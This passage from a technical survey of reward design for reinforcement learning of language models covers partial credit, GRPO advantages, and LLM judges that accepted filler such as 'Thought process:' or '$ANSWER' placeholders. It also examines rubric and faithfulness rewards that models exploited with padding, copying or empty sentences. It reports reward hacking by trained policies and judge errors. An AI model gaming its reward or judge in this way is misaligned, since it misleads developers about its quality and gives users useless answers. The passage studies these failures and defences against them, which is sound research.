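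Structured outputs let a designer give credit for separate parts. *ToolRL* (2025) trained instruction-tuned models to make tool calls, which are requests to another program that name a tool and fill in its parameters. Its correctness reward adds a score for the tool's name, a score for the names of the parameters and one point for each correct value. It divides the total R by the maximum possible score S and rescales the result:

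correctness = 6 × R/S − 3.

The model gets one more point for the required format. If the right call asks a weather tool about Paris on Monday, S is 4, with one point for the tool, one for the parameter names and two for the values:

| Response | R | Correctness | Format | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right call | 4 | +3 | 1 | 4 |
| Right tool, wrong day | 3 | +1.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Wrong tool, same parameters and values | 3 | +1.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
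| Apology without a call | 0 | −3 | 0 | −3 |

Filler gets the lowest possible reward. But the formula, as printed, also gives a call to the wrong tool the same reward as a call with a single wrong value. If a user asks about the weather, a call for train times still earns credit for filling in "Paris" and "Monday" correctly, even though the result is useless to the user. *MATCH* (2026) calls this credit leakage and fixes it with a gate, so that arguments earn credit only if the tool's name is right. It also gives a fixed penalty to a response that omits a required call.

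*ToolRL* reports accuracy about 10 points higher than supervised training on the same amount of data for Qwen2.5 models, but this comparison again tests the whole method. *AdaReasoner* (2026) comes closer to testing the reward itself. It trained a model on visual tasks in runs of 100 steps, changing only the weight of the tool reward relative to the accuracy reward. The overall score was 71.5% with no tool reward, 70.6% with half the weight of accuracy, 78.7% with equal weight and 93.3% with double weight. Nearly all the gain came from navigation tasks, since the model was already right on 95% of verification tasks. The smallest tool reward did not help, so the improvement was less consistent than the paper's summary suggests.

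*SAIL-RL* (2025), which trained models to reason about images, found instead that rewards of 0 or 1 beat continuous scores between 0 and 1 by about 3.2 points on average. The paper attributes this to noise in the continuous scores, which GRPO can greatly amplify. If eight answers are equally wrong but a noisy scorer gives four of them 0.31 and the other four 0.29, their advantages are +1 and −1, the same as if four were right and four wrong. A few well-separated levels, such as 0, 0.5 and 1, avoid most of this problem while still distinguishing near misses from filler.

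### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that one form of added reward never changes which policies are best. The designer chooses a potential Φ, a function that assigns a number to every state. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text written so far. At each step from state s to state s′, the designer adds

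γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor, which reduces the weight of later rewards. Any policy that is optimal with these terms is also optimal without them, and the reverse is true as well. Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn (2023), in *A Reminder of its Brittleness*, restate the guarantee for rewards that depend on how well an agent follows written instructions.

The proof rests on cancellation. With γ = 1, the terms for an answer of T tokens add up to

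[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_{T−1})] = Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

The standard version sets the potential of every finished answer to zero, because no later step can subtract it. The total is then −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the prompt.

Suppose the potential is 0.2 at the date prompt, 0.6 once the model has written "1994-", and 0 once it has written "I'm sorry". If the model answers with a date, it gains 0.4 when it writes the year and loses 0.6 at the end, a total of −0.2. If it apologizes, it loses 0.2 at the start and nothing at the end, which is also −0.2. With a discount factor below 1, the discounted total is still −Φ(s₀).

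GRPO usually scores an output as a whole and subtracts the group's mean, so this constant cancels out and this kind of shaping can't distinguish a near miss from an apology. It could still help an algorithm that gives each token its own advantage, because the model receives the 0.4 just as it writes the year.

Giving a finished near miss a reward of 0.5 amounts to giving that answer a final potential of 0.5. Its total is then 0.5 higher than an apology's, and the theorem no longer applies. The credit can still be harmless. If a policy can learn to write the exact answer every time, it receives a reward of 1 and remains the best policy as long as the credit is below 1. The credit can do harm when the model can't be sure of the exact answer, or when reaching that answer incurs a large KL penalty.

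### When a safe near miss beats an attempt

Suppose a model can produce a near miss without fail and earn c, or attempt the exact answer, succeed with probability p and earn nothing if it fails. The near miss has the higher expected reward whenever

c > p.

With a credit of 0.5, a model that succeeds at 30% of its attempts at an exact answer gets more reward by never attempting one. A higher credit raises the success rate a model needs before exact answers are worth trying.

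The condition changes if failed attempts earn partial credit. Under the reward of Clay and colleagues, a response with the first four steps right and a wrong final number earns 0.35. If an attempt at 117 succeeds with probability p and otherwise ends this way, it earns p + 0.35 × (1 − p) on average. This exceeds the guaranteed 0.6 for 118 when p is above about 38%. Without the process score, p would have to exceed 60%.

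A designer can remove the incentive to give only a partial answer by giving partial credit for something the full answer also contains. Suppose a question asks for a complete date, and any answer with the right year earns c. If a model has the year right, adding a month and day gives it an expected reward of p + (1 − p)c, where p is the probability that the full date is correct. This is more than c for any p above zero. But the rule also rewards the model for inventing a month and day, when stopping at the year would be more honest and, for many users, more helpful.

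The unaltered model in the AIME experiment began with a success rate of 3.9%, far below the threshold, and still ended at 92.2%. The inequality treats p as fixed, but training can raise it. Whenever the model sampled the correct answer, 117, it earned more reward than it would have for 118, and the update reinforced the reasoning that led to 117. The condition is therefore most serious when the model succeeds only by luck and training can't make it more reliable, as with a fact it never learned. It is also serious for the version that avoided 117, which never sampled the answer and so gave training no correct response to reinforce.

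A KL penalty adds a cost even when the model could learn the exact answer. The best policy then gives each output a probability proportional to its starting probability times e^(r/β). Suppose the starting model writes the exact answer 0.3% of the time, a near miss 30% of the time and apologies otherwise, and that β is 0.1:

| Credit for the near miss | Exact answers under the best policy |
|---|---|
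| 0 | 98.5% |
| 0.5 | 59% |
| 0.8 | 7% |

These percentages describe where unlimited training would end. With no credit, a real run might never sample enough exact answers to get there.

Evidence that partial credit can slow learning also comes from outside language modelling. Huang and colleagues trained agents to play *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which rewards are rare, and gave them extra rewards for following written instructions. A learned model scored how well their behaviour matched the instructions and gave partial matches a reduced reward instead of none, so the agents could collect rewards for the wrong actions. The researchers showed mathematically that progress towards acceptable policies slows as the expected reward for partial matches approaches that for success. In their experiments, agents with the language rewards learned more slowly than agents that used only a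 strong exploration method, which rewarded them for reaching unfamiliar states. But the language rewards helped an agent that explored poorly. Partial credit thus seems most useful to a model that rarely succeeds by itself, which is also the main finding of the AIME experiment.

### Failed answers with positive advantages

In *CoRPO*, Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025) object that GRPO can reinforce an answer known to be wrong just because the rest of its group is worse. They trained Qwen3-8B to rate two candidate solutions to a problem, one correct and one incorrect. The model earned 1 or 0.5 for rating the correct solution higher, depending on the difference between the ratings, and −1 or −2 for failing to do so. In one example, an output that rated the wrong solution higher earned −1, but the group's mean was −1.125, so the output had an advantage of +0.125 before standardisation. In a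 representative batch from early in training, 18% of the outputs failed to rate the correct solution higher but had positive advantages.

Their method, Correctness-Relative Policy Optimization (CoRPO), puts a floor under the baseline:

baseline = max(correctness threshold, group mean).

With CoRPO's threshold set to 0, the failure in the example gets −1 instead of +0.125. Once the group's mean rises above the threshold, CoRPO works like GRPO and scores correct answers relative to each other. CoRPO used the group mean for about 30% of outputs early in training, and this share later rose to 80%.

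The measured differences between CoRPO and GRPO are small. After training on coding problems, CoRPO found the right verdict in at least one of 16 attempts on 87.2% of coding problems, compared with 87.8% for GRPO. On mathematics problems, which neither model had trained on, CoRPO scored 90.1% and GRPO 88.8%. After training on mathematics, CoRPO was 0.9 points behind GRPO on mathematics and 0.5 points ahead on coding. Garg and colleagues conclude that CoRPO generalises better, but its advantage on coding after training on mathematics is slight.

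A floor also changes less than its description suggests. Take the policy that writes near misses 30% of the time and apologies 70% of the time, with a credit of 0.5, and set the threshold at 0.6. Every near miss now gets −0.1 and every apology gets −0.6. On average, the near miss's score still changes by

0.3 × (−0.1) × 0.7 + 0.7 × (−0.6) × (−0.3) = +0.105,

exactly as before. Pushing apologies down harder than near misses has the same average effect as pushing near misses up, because a fixed baseline doesn't alter the average update. In practice the floor does make a difference, since real groups are small and the baseline switches between the threshold and the mean. But a designer who wants credit to separate near misses from filler can use such a floor without losing that benefit.

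*GDEPO* (Yan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) applies a stricter rule to mathematical proofs that a program can check. When few of a group's proofs are correct, correctness alone decides whether a proof's advantage is positive or negative, and other qualities, such as brevity, affect only the advantage's size. A failed proof therefore can't get a positive advantage for being short. If no proof in a group is correct, the method samples again, up to a set limit. Yan and colleagues report an 84% improvement on the hardest of their three benchmarks, but that figure covers the whole method, which also takes extra training steps on difficult problems.

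### Bonuses that collapsed training

A reward with several parts can fail completely if one part is badly chosen. In *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad (2026) had the language model Kimi K2 write 50 reward functions over five rounds. They added each function to three fixed rewards, two for format and one for the answer, and tested the combination by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on school mathematics problems for 500 steps of GRPO. Before each new round, they showed Kimi K2 the ranked results.

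The fixed answer reward already gave partial credit. It awarded 3.0 for an exact match, 0.9 for a number within 10% of the right one and 0.5 for a number within 20%, and it deducted 1.5 for other wrong numbers and 2.5 for a missing answer. Numerical distance is a poor guide to the quality of the reasoning. If the answer is 200, a guess of 190 receives 0.9, while a careful solution in which the model forgets to halve the final result gives 400 and loses 1.5.

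With the fixed rewards alone, the model reached an accuracy of 43.8%. Three of the new functions made it far worse:

| Added reward | Accuracy | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| +5 for a correct answer with at most 30 words of reasoning, less for longer reasoning | 3.0% | Almost no reasoning, then an arbitrary number |
| −1 if the right answer appears in the reasoning, otherwise +1 | 5.5% | Reasoning that avoids the right number, then a guess |
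| +3 for reasoning of 100 to 400 characters, otherwise −1 | 9.4% | Short, unfinished derivations |

Ahmadi and colleagues blame strong penalties that apply whether or not the answer is correct and dominate training before the model has learned to solve problems. This explanation fits the second and third functions well, but it fits the first less well because a wrong answer earns none of the +5. The fixed rewards may explain the rest. A wrong number in the required tags earned 3.5 points, while an apology without the tags lost 6.5, so a correctly formatted guess still scored much higher than filler once the model had stopped reasoning and right answers had become rare.

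Other functions that ignored correctness worked well. The best of the 50 gave up to 3 points for separate lines of reasoning and brought accuracy to 64.9%. The trained model's correct responses averaged more lines than its incorrect ones (6.5 against 5.5) and had a higher share of lines with arithmetic, which suggests that it didn't exploit the function with empty padding, though that looks easy to do. Eight of the ten best functions used three or more levels of reward, but this is weak evidence for graded rewards without knowing how many of the other 40 did the same. The researchers used the same 1,319 test questions to rank the functions and to compute the final scores, so the best results are probably somewhat inflated, but the collapses are too large to be explained this way.

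A short trial run would have exposed all three bad functions. Average reward can rise while accuracy falls, so a designer should track exact accuracy separately and read some of the outputs.

### Fading partial credit out

The value of partial credit depends on how often the model already succeeds. In the quotation task of Clay and colleagues, the edit-distance reward helped models that rarely produced the quotation. But a model that had already learned it through fine-tuning ended with fewer exact matches under that reward than under the strict one. Clay and colleagues suggest that the graded reward gave too little incentive to be exact. One wrong letter in 68 lowers the reward by only about 0.015. These results support starting with a graded reward and moving to a strict one as success becomes common, but the study did not test this, because each run used a single reward throughout.

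GRPO does part of the fading automatically, because a near miss gets a positive advantage only while its credit is above the group's mean reward. For a group of eight with one near miss worth 0.5, some exact answers and apologies for the rest, the advantages are:

| Exact answers | Near miss | Each apology |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 1 | +0.90 | −0.54 |
| 4 | −0.13 | −1.21 |
| 6 | −0.90 | −2.33 |

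By the time half the answers are exact, training discourages the near miss, though still less than it discourages an apology.

Gradually shrinking the credit affects groups unevenly under GRPO. In a group with one exact answer and one near miss, the near miss's advantage turns negative once the credit falls below 1/7. In a group with no exact answer, a lone near miss keeps nearly the same advantage until the credit reaches zero. For a smooth transition under GRPO, a designer can instead keep the credit at its original value but give it on a shrinking share of prompts. Dr. GRPO avoids the problem because its advantages shrink with the credit.

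When to remove partial credit should depend on the prompt. A fixed schedule removes it from easy and hard prompts at the same step, although the model may have mastered the easy ones and never solved the hard ones. Giving credit only in groups with no exact answer is a simple alternative, but it makes the reward erratic. The same near miss gets +2.65 in one group and −0.38 in the next because another sample in the second group was exact, and there it ties with the apologies again. Basing the decision on a running estimate of the prompt's success rate over several visits would be steadier.

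If the model still never answers a prompt exactly, removing partial credit brings back groups in which every answer is marked wrong, and a KL penalty can then make apologies common again. Whether to keep the credit depends on how useful the near miss is to a user. Someone who asked for a date can use 1994-3-7, so permanent credit for it does little harm. For a competition problem, 118 is wrong, so credit for it should eventually end.

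## A judge model that paid for opening phrases

Developers often use judge models to grade free-text answers because these models can compare an answer's meaning with the reference. A judge model can recognise "the seventh of March 1994" as the right date, which matching rules and edit distance can't do. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run in which such a judge rewarded opening phrases with no answer after them.

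### The collapsed run

The policy was Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, and the judge was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, about ten times its size. The training data were 30,000 questions from a web-based collection. The judge received the question, the reference answer and the policy's response, then output YES for a reward of 1 or NO for a reward of 0. Training used REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient method, with four samples per question and a KL penalty weight of 0.01.

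During training, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and the KL divergence from the starting model surged. Zhao and colleagues then gave the trained model 5,000 new questions. It replied to 94.26% of them with "Thought Process:" and nothing else, and to another 3.00% with "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge marked about 90% of the responses correct, so a developer who watched only the reward would have thought the model was doing very well.

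The policy-gradient update explains how this can happen quickly. Suppose the judge accepts the bare opening 90% of the time, while the policy's real attempts succeed 40% of the time. If the policy writes the opening with probability p and otherwise makes a real attempt, the softmax update raises the opening's score by

p × (1 − p) × (0.9 − 0.4).

The increase is 0.005 at p = 1% and 0.125 at p = 50%, which is 25 times as large. Training can look normal for a long time and then collapse within a few steps.

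The KL penalty was too weak to prevent this collapse. Many models often write "Let's solve this problem step by step", but they seldom end the response there. If the starting model does so once in a million samples, making that output almost certain gives a KL divergence of about 13.8, the natural logarithm of a million. With a weight of 0.01, the penalty is only 0.14, while the opening gains 0.5 in expected reward. The run also normalised its rewards, which changes the exact balance. The policy was a base model, so the collapse didn't depend on instruction tuning, though a tuned model that already favours stock openings may collapse sooner.

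Controlled experiments support this account. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty reward programs and judges, describes one in which Egashira and colleagues added errors to a correct checker for arithmetic problems. When the checker also rewarded responses for containing "python", the model's accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under the correct checker. When it rewarded the opening "Certainly" instead, accuracy was 64.3%. The model didn't exploit an error that gave a reward only half the time, because solving the problems earned more reward. The damage depended on how much a trigger such as "python" increased the reward and how often the model used it initially.

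### Why an empty response could pass

In their later tests, Zhao and colleagues told general-purpose judges to compare only the final answer with the reference, and to output NO if the solution was unclear, incomplete or ambiguous. An opening phrase contains no final answer, so a judge that followed these instructions would reject it.

They conjecture that large judges tend to solve the question themselves and then compare their own solution with the reference. If the two agree, the judge outputs YES, whatever the response contained. They had sometimes seen Claude 4 do this, though other models rarely did so openly. To test the idea, they removed the question from the prompt, which left the judge with nothing to solve. For Qwen2.5-72B, the average share of filler responses marked correct changed as follows:

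| Questions | With the question in the prompt | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-subject (facts and common sense) | 51.4% | 4.9% |
| NaturalReasoning (open-ended) | 62.3% | 50.1% |
| GSM8K (primary-school arithmetic) | 87.6% | 0.0% |
| MATH (secondary-school mathematics) | 78.7% | 2.8% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 54.0% | 0.0% |

The mathematics results fit the conjecture, but the NaturalReasoning result doesn't fit well, since the judge still accepted half the filler without seeing a question. Another result in the same study also counts against the conjecture. A judge that relied on its own solutions should accept less filler on problems it can't solve. AIME problems are far harder than GSM8K problems, and Qwen2.5-72B did accept less filler on AIME, but Llama-3-70B accepted slightly more, 89.1% on AIME compared with 83.4% on GSM8K.

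A second collapse suggests another explanation. *Improving Data and Reward Design for Scientific Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes Dr. SCI, a collection of about a million science questions with a training method built around it. The prompt asked the model to end its response with a box, replacing the placeholder word ANSWER inside it with its own answer. A program extracted the contents of the box, and a judge compared them with the reference. In an early experiment with 100,000 examples, the judge accepted the unfilled placeholder "$ANSWER". The model soon wrote nothing but placeholders, and the run collapsed in less than one pass through the data.

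This judge explained its verdicts in writing. For a question about the function of the nauplius larva, an early stage of crustacean life, the extracted answer was "$ANSWER". The judge wrote that the candidate had described dispersal, feeding and growth, quoted a full sentence that was not in the extracted answer, and accepted the answer. In a second example, the sentence it attributed to the candidate was the reference answer word for word. The judge seems to have substituted the reference for the missing answer and then found that the two matched.

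A judge can make this mistake even if it can't solve the problem or hasn't seen the question, so the mistake could explain the results that the self-solving conjecture does not. However, Chen and colleagues chose these two examples to illustrate a failure, and a model's written explanation may not reflect how it reached its verdict.

### How often judges accepted filler

After the collapsed run, Zhao and colleagues tested a range of judges with ten responses that contain no answer. Four were a space, a full stop, a comma and a colon. The other six were "Thought process:", "Let's solve this problem step by step.", "Solution", and the word for "solution" in Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. They submitted each string as the response to every question in the five sets, which contain between 933 and 6,000 questions each, and counted every YES from a judge as a false positive.

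| Judge | "Thought process:" on multi-subject questions | "Thought process:" on MATH | Average over all strings and sets | Highest rate for any string and set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 73.0% | 88.7% | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 67.0% | 87.8% | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 28.9% | 22.3% | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.7% | 24.2% | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.5% | 23.8% | 12.4% | 57.7% |
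| o1 | 3.4% | 10.8% | 6.0% | 37.3% |

Claude 4 rarely accepted filler answers on the multi-subject data, but on MATH it accepted a single space 57.7% of the time. General-Verifier, a judge trained for this kind of checking, accepted "Thought process:" on 87.0% of AIME problems but "Solution" on 0.1%. When a judge supplies the reward, its highest acceptance rate matters more than its average, because a policy needs only one string that works and that it sometimes writes.

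Ordinary tests of judges can miss this weakness. Qwen2.5-72B's agreement with human graders had a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. It also gave the right verdict on 94.3% of the cases in VerifyBench, a public test for judges. But the agreement test used a model's genuine attempts to answer, whereas reinforcement learning also rewards any odd outputs the judge accepts.

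A larger judge was no safer. Among Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the smallest accepted the least filler, but its agreement with humans was only 0.10, which made it nearly useless as a judge. The 7 and 14 billion parameter models combined fairly low false-positive rates with good agreement, but the rates rose again at 32 and 72 billion.

The newest judge in the table dates from May 2025, and Gupta and Joshi still use the 2025 figures for these strings in October 2026, so it is unclear how often the judges of 2026 would accept them. Newer models make fewer mistakes on a different task. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured how often judges wrongly credited a response with meeting a specific criterion. On medical questions, these errors made up 4.4% of GPT-5's verdicts and 10.3% of GPT-4o-mini's. But the responses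 were full answers, and a judge that is accurate on those can still accept a response that contains only a colon.

Gupta and Joshi report a later experiment on MATH in which five of ten training runs with a yes-or-no judge also collapsed, mostly to empty outputs. The habit became established within about 170 steps. The runs differed only in their random seeds, so one successful run is weak evidence that a judge is safe.

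### Training a judge to reject openings

Zhao and colleagues repaired the judge by adding filler to its training data:

1. They took 160,000 existing examples, each with a question, a reference answer, a model's response and a verdict.
2. They sampled 20,000 of the questions and had GPT-4o-mini write a step-by-step solution to each.
3. They kept only the first sentence of each solution, which usually just restated the task. One such sentence announced that the problem required the mode, median and average of some students' donations.
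4. They labelled all 20,000 sentences NO and checked that none of the ten test strings was among them.
5. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the combined 180,000 examples to predict the verdict.

The resulting models are called Master-RMs, short for master reward models. The smaller one accepted filler 0.1% of the time on average, and at most 2.9% for any one filler string on any one dataset. The larger one averaged 0.8%, with a maximum of 5.4%. Both had their highest rates on NaturalReasoning.

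Most of this improvement came from the ordinary examples. Another team had already fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the original 160,000, and that judge's average rate was 1.1%, compared with 12.6% for the untuned model, though the two judges used different prompts. The added sentences lowered the average to 0.1% and the maximum from 11.5% to 2.9%. The verdicts in the original data came from Qwen2.5-72B, the judge that had caused the collapse. Training on those verdicts could evidently make a smaller model able to judge real responses, although Qwen2.5-72B itself accepted filler.

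A judge could also avoid false positives by rejecting nearly everything, so five of the researchers graded 500 responses without help from language models and compared the judges' verdicts with their majority verdict. Agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.90 for the smaller Master-RM, 0.87 for the larger one, 0.90 for GPT-4o, and 0.91 for the judge trained without the added sentences. Training on those sentences therefore lowered ordinary accuracy little, if at all.

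The stronger objection is that Zhao and colleagues tested the repaired judges only on fixed strings and did not report using one to provide the reward in reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, a policy keeps producing new outputs and makes more of whatever the judge accepts. The added training sentences are all openings, and the researchers suggest that phrases from the end of a solution, such as remarks about checking one's work, might also fool a judge. A developer could repeat the repair during training by collecting outputs the judge wrongly accepted and labelling them NO, but would first have to notice them.

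### Other defences

A program that rejects the ten strings would miss similar phrases that judge models also accept. Zhao and colleagues searched about 1.5 million short texts for ones resembling their English openings. GPT-4o accepted one of these, "Let's do this step by step.", on 50.0% of GSM8K problems.

Asking the judge to reason first and taking a majority vote over five verdicts had mixed results. Qwen2.5-72B's average rate fell from 66.8% to 50.9%, but its rate on GSM8K rose from 87.6% to 95.5%. Qwen2.5-7B's average rose from 12.6% to 40.4%. Voting helps when a judge's errors are occasional and vary between samples. If a judge accepts a string more than half the time, majority voting makes acceptance more likely. Combining different judges may also help less than expected. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine frontier judges made such similar errors that they were worth only about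 two independent votes.

Removing the question from the judge's prompt worked much better for mathematics, where a number or formula can usually be compared with the reference. It did little for Qwen2.5-72B on open-ended questions. Removing the question can also make a correct verdict impossible. If the reference is 1994-03-07 and the response is 07/03/1994, the judge may need the question to know whether the day or the month comes first.

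Chen and colleagues instead rewrote the judge's prompt, instructing it to check first that the answer was complete and meaningful, and to answer "No" when in doubt. The prompt listed "$ANSWER" and "X" as examples to reject. This addressed the known placeholder, but the judge still made other errors. It rejected a correct definition of a leiomyoma, a benign tumour of smooth muscle, because the definition left out details such as where these tumours usually occur. It also accepted an answer about low haemoglobin that covered only one of the four conditions in the reference. Training with this judge lowered the model's score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, from 47.5% to 42.7%, even though the average reward was high.

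Changing the type of judge may be more effective. The judges in these experiments are generative, meaning they write their verdict as text. A discriminative judge outputs a score directly. Gupta and Joshi describe a comparison in which simple patterns fooled generative judges in up to 77.9% of cases, while discriminative judges stayed robust. In training, a policy learned to exploit a fine-tuned generative judge but not a discriminative one. However, other learned scorers have failed in training, including some that grade each step of the reasoning.

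### Scoring answers with a rubric

A yes-or-no judge can give filler the full reward with a single mistake. A rubric splits the decision into separate criteria, so the judge has to make many mistakes to do the same. Chen and colleagues had OpenAI's o3 write rubrics for their open-ended questions, with an average of 14.5 items each. The judge decides whether a response satisfies each item, and a separate check compares the final answer with the reference. The reward is

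R = (w_ans × j_ans + Σ w_i × j_i) / (w_ans + Σ w_i),

where each j is 1 if the response passes and 0 if it fails. The final answer has a weight of 4.0. An essential item has a weight of 1.0, an important one 0.7, an optional one 0.3 and a pitfall, meaning a common mistake to avoid, 0.9.

One of their examples asks about the features of archosaurs, the group that includes birds and crocodiles. It has four essential items, four important ones, two optional ones and four pitfalls, which together with the final answer have a total weight of 15. The formula gives these rewards, if avoiding a pitfall counts as a pass:

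| Response | Reward |
|---|---|
| Placeholder, all verdicts correct | 0.18 |
| Placeholder, final answer wrongly accepted | 0.45 |
| Three essential and two important items met, no pitfalls, final answer rejected | 0.53 |
| All items met, final answer rejected | 0.73 |

The placeholder gets some credit because it makes no claims and so avoids three of the pitfalls. It doesn't avoid the fourth, which is failing to compare archosaurs with other reptiles. Even with a mistaken verdict on its final answer, the placeholder scores lower than the serious attempt in the third row. The rubric thus separates filler from near misses, as partial credit does. When the judge checks an item, it sees only the question, that item and the response. It has no reference answer to copy, though the item itself describes the missing content.

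The last row casts doubt on Chen and colleagues' claim that partial rubric credit cannot compensate for a wrong final answer. The final answer has the largest single weight, but here the other items together outweigh it by 11 to 4. Chen and colleagues mention an optional gate that would enforce the rule more reliably, generally keeping the reward at or below 0.5 unless the final answer is correct.

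With this reward, the GPQA-Diamond score rose from 47.5% to 50.8%. An earlier rubric method without a separate answer check reached 48.7% and encouraged long responses, which averaged more than 8,192 tokens after 100 steps. The researchers partly blame the narrow spread of its rewards. Under GRPO, a narrow spread is harmful mainly because it amplifies the effect of random errors in the judge's verdicts.

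### What rubrics leave open

Mahmoud and colleagues examined whether a policy can exploit the rubric judge. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, using either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Every 25 steps, they asked three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, whether the responses met the criteria that the judge had newly credited. They counted a credit as wrong only if all three rejected it.

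With the weaker judge, the share of wrong credits rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and did not rise. In 34.6% of all wrong credits, the judge had treated something absent or unstated as present in the response. This resembles the placeholder cases in Dr. SCI, although the responses here were real attempts. A rubric therefore limits how much reward one such error can add, but it doesn't stop the judge from making the error.

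The weaker judge's reward was still at or near its highest point when training ended, so it gave no sign of a problem. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a warning signal that needs no second judge. They sample responses from the policy while it can see the rubric, then measure how much less likely it would be to write the same responses without the rubric. This difference shrinks as the policy learns the rubric's criteria. With the weaker judge, it stopped shrinking partway through training, around the time the stronger models' scores peaked.

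Even an accurate judge can reward padding if the rubric mainly gives credit for including content. In the rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues analysed, 90.2% of the weight was for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, and only 8.6% was for being correct or leaving something out. After training on medical questions with the stronger judge, the three frontier models preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the starting model's answers on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

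The drop in quality is only correlated with the rubrics' emphasis on content, and the researchers trained each configuration only once. Still, the results suggest that rubrics guard better against filler than against padding. A bare "Thought process:" meets almost none of the criteria for content, whereas a standard disclaimer at the end of a real answer may meet one. Liu and Wang's rubric-trained model showed a similar tendency, adding summaries and claims of success to its answers.

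Researchers are testing several remedies. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately give a judge known biases to see when a policy starts to exploit them. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out some criteria at random at each training step, which makes it harder for the policy to tailor its answers to a fixed list. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair faulty rubrics before training begins. Changing or repairing the criteria would not be enough if the judge fills in missing content for whichever criterion it is checking. A simple precaution is to test the judge on blank responses, bare openings and unfilled placeholders before training, and on the policy's own shortest outputs as training proceeds.

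## A faithfulness reward that paid for empty sentences

Search assistants often answer questions from passages that a program has just retrieved. There are many good ways to write such an answer, so developers seldom have a reference to match it against. They can instead use a checker, a model trained to decide whether a text supports a statement, and reward the share of an answer's sentences that the passages support. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, studied what models learn from this faithfulness reward. For an answer y with n sentences, it is

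R(y) = (number of sentences with g(y_s, P) ≥ 0.5) / n,

where g(y_s, P) is the checker's probability that the passages P support the sentence y_s.

The reward doesn't depend on how much of the question the answer covers. Suppose the passages describe a film and a model can write three sentences about it. The checker accepts "A film was made." with probability 0.99, a sentence naming the director with probability 0.90 and one giving the release date with probability 0.70. The expected reward is the average of these probabilities across the sentences the model writes, so it is 0.86 for all three and 0.99 for "A film was made." alone. An average can't exceed its largest member, so adding sentences can't raise the expected reward above that of the single sentence most likely to be accepted.

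Pham and colleagues call a sentence vacuous if the checker still accepts it when given only the question instead of the passages. For example, if the question asks who directed a film, the sentence "A film was made" is vacuous because the question already implies it.

### Shorter, emptier and copied answers

The researchers used this reward to train two instruction-tuned models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, and tested them on ASQA, a set of factual questions that call for long answers. Exact match here is the share of ASQA's short reference answers that appear anywhere in the reply, so it falls when content is missing but not when the model adds words.

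| Model and training | Reward | Words per answer | Copied words | Vacuous sentences | Refusals | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, before training | 87.3 | 24.0 | 45.5% | 25.8% | 7.0% | 35.2% |
| Llama, GRPO | 99.8 | 7.6 | 4.6% | 58.9% | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| Qwen, before training | 87.1 | 73.5 | 38.8% | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| Qwen, GRPO | 98.9 | 13.7 | 72.8% | 18.1% | 0.0% | 27.6% |
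| Qwen, GRPO with KL penalty | 92.3 | 60.0 | 39.2% | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| Qwen, GRPO with KL and copy penalties | 92.0 | 36.9 | 11.8% | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2% |

Llama came to use a template, and its most frequent sentences were "A film was made." and "A song was released." Its answers received almost the maximum reward but contained almost none of the reference answers. Qwen shortened its answers from 74 to 14 words and took most of those words from the passages. After training, 81.0% of its answers contained no sentence of its own, although it was prompted to answer "in your own words".

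Pham and colleagues count a sentence as copied if at least half its words lie in runs of five or more words that also appear in the passages, and as authored otherwise. In samples from the untrained Qwen model, the checker rejected 15.3% of authored sentences but only 4.2% of copied ones. If ρ is the share of sentences that are copied, and s_c and s_a are the shares of copied and authored sentences that the checker accepts, the reward is

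R = s_a + ρ(s_c − s_a).

At Qwen's rates, replacing every authored sentence with a copied one would raise the reward from 0.847 to 0.958 without making any of the model's own statements more reliable. Human labellers also found more errors in authored sentences (12.2%) than in copied ones (1.9%) in a separate collection of model answers.

A copied sentence may answer the question, so it is not necessarily filler, and the researchers accept that some applications call for quotation. But the large drop in Qwen's exact match shows that its short extracts left out much of what its longer answers had contained. It is unclear why one model copied and the other wrote empty sentences. Each model had only one such run, so the difference could be due to chance.

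### How penalties moved the problem

A KL penalty kept Qwen's copying near its original level, but refusals rose from 6.1% to 14.7% and vacuous sentences also became more common. The starting model already refused fairly often, so the KL penalty for refusing somewhat more often was probably small.

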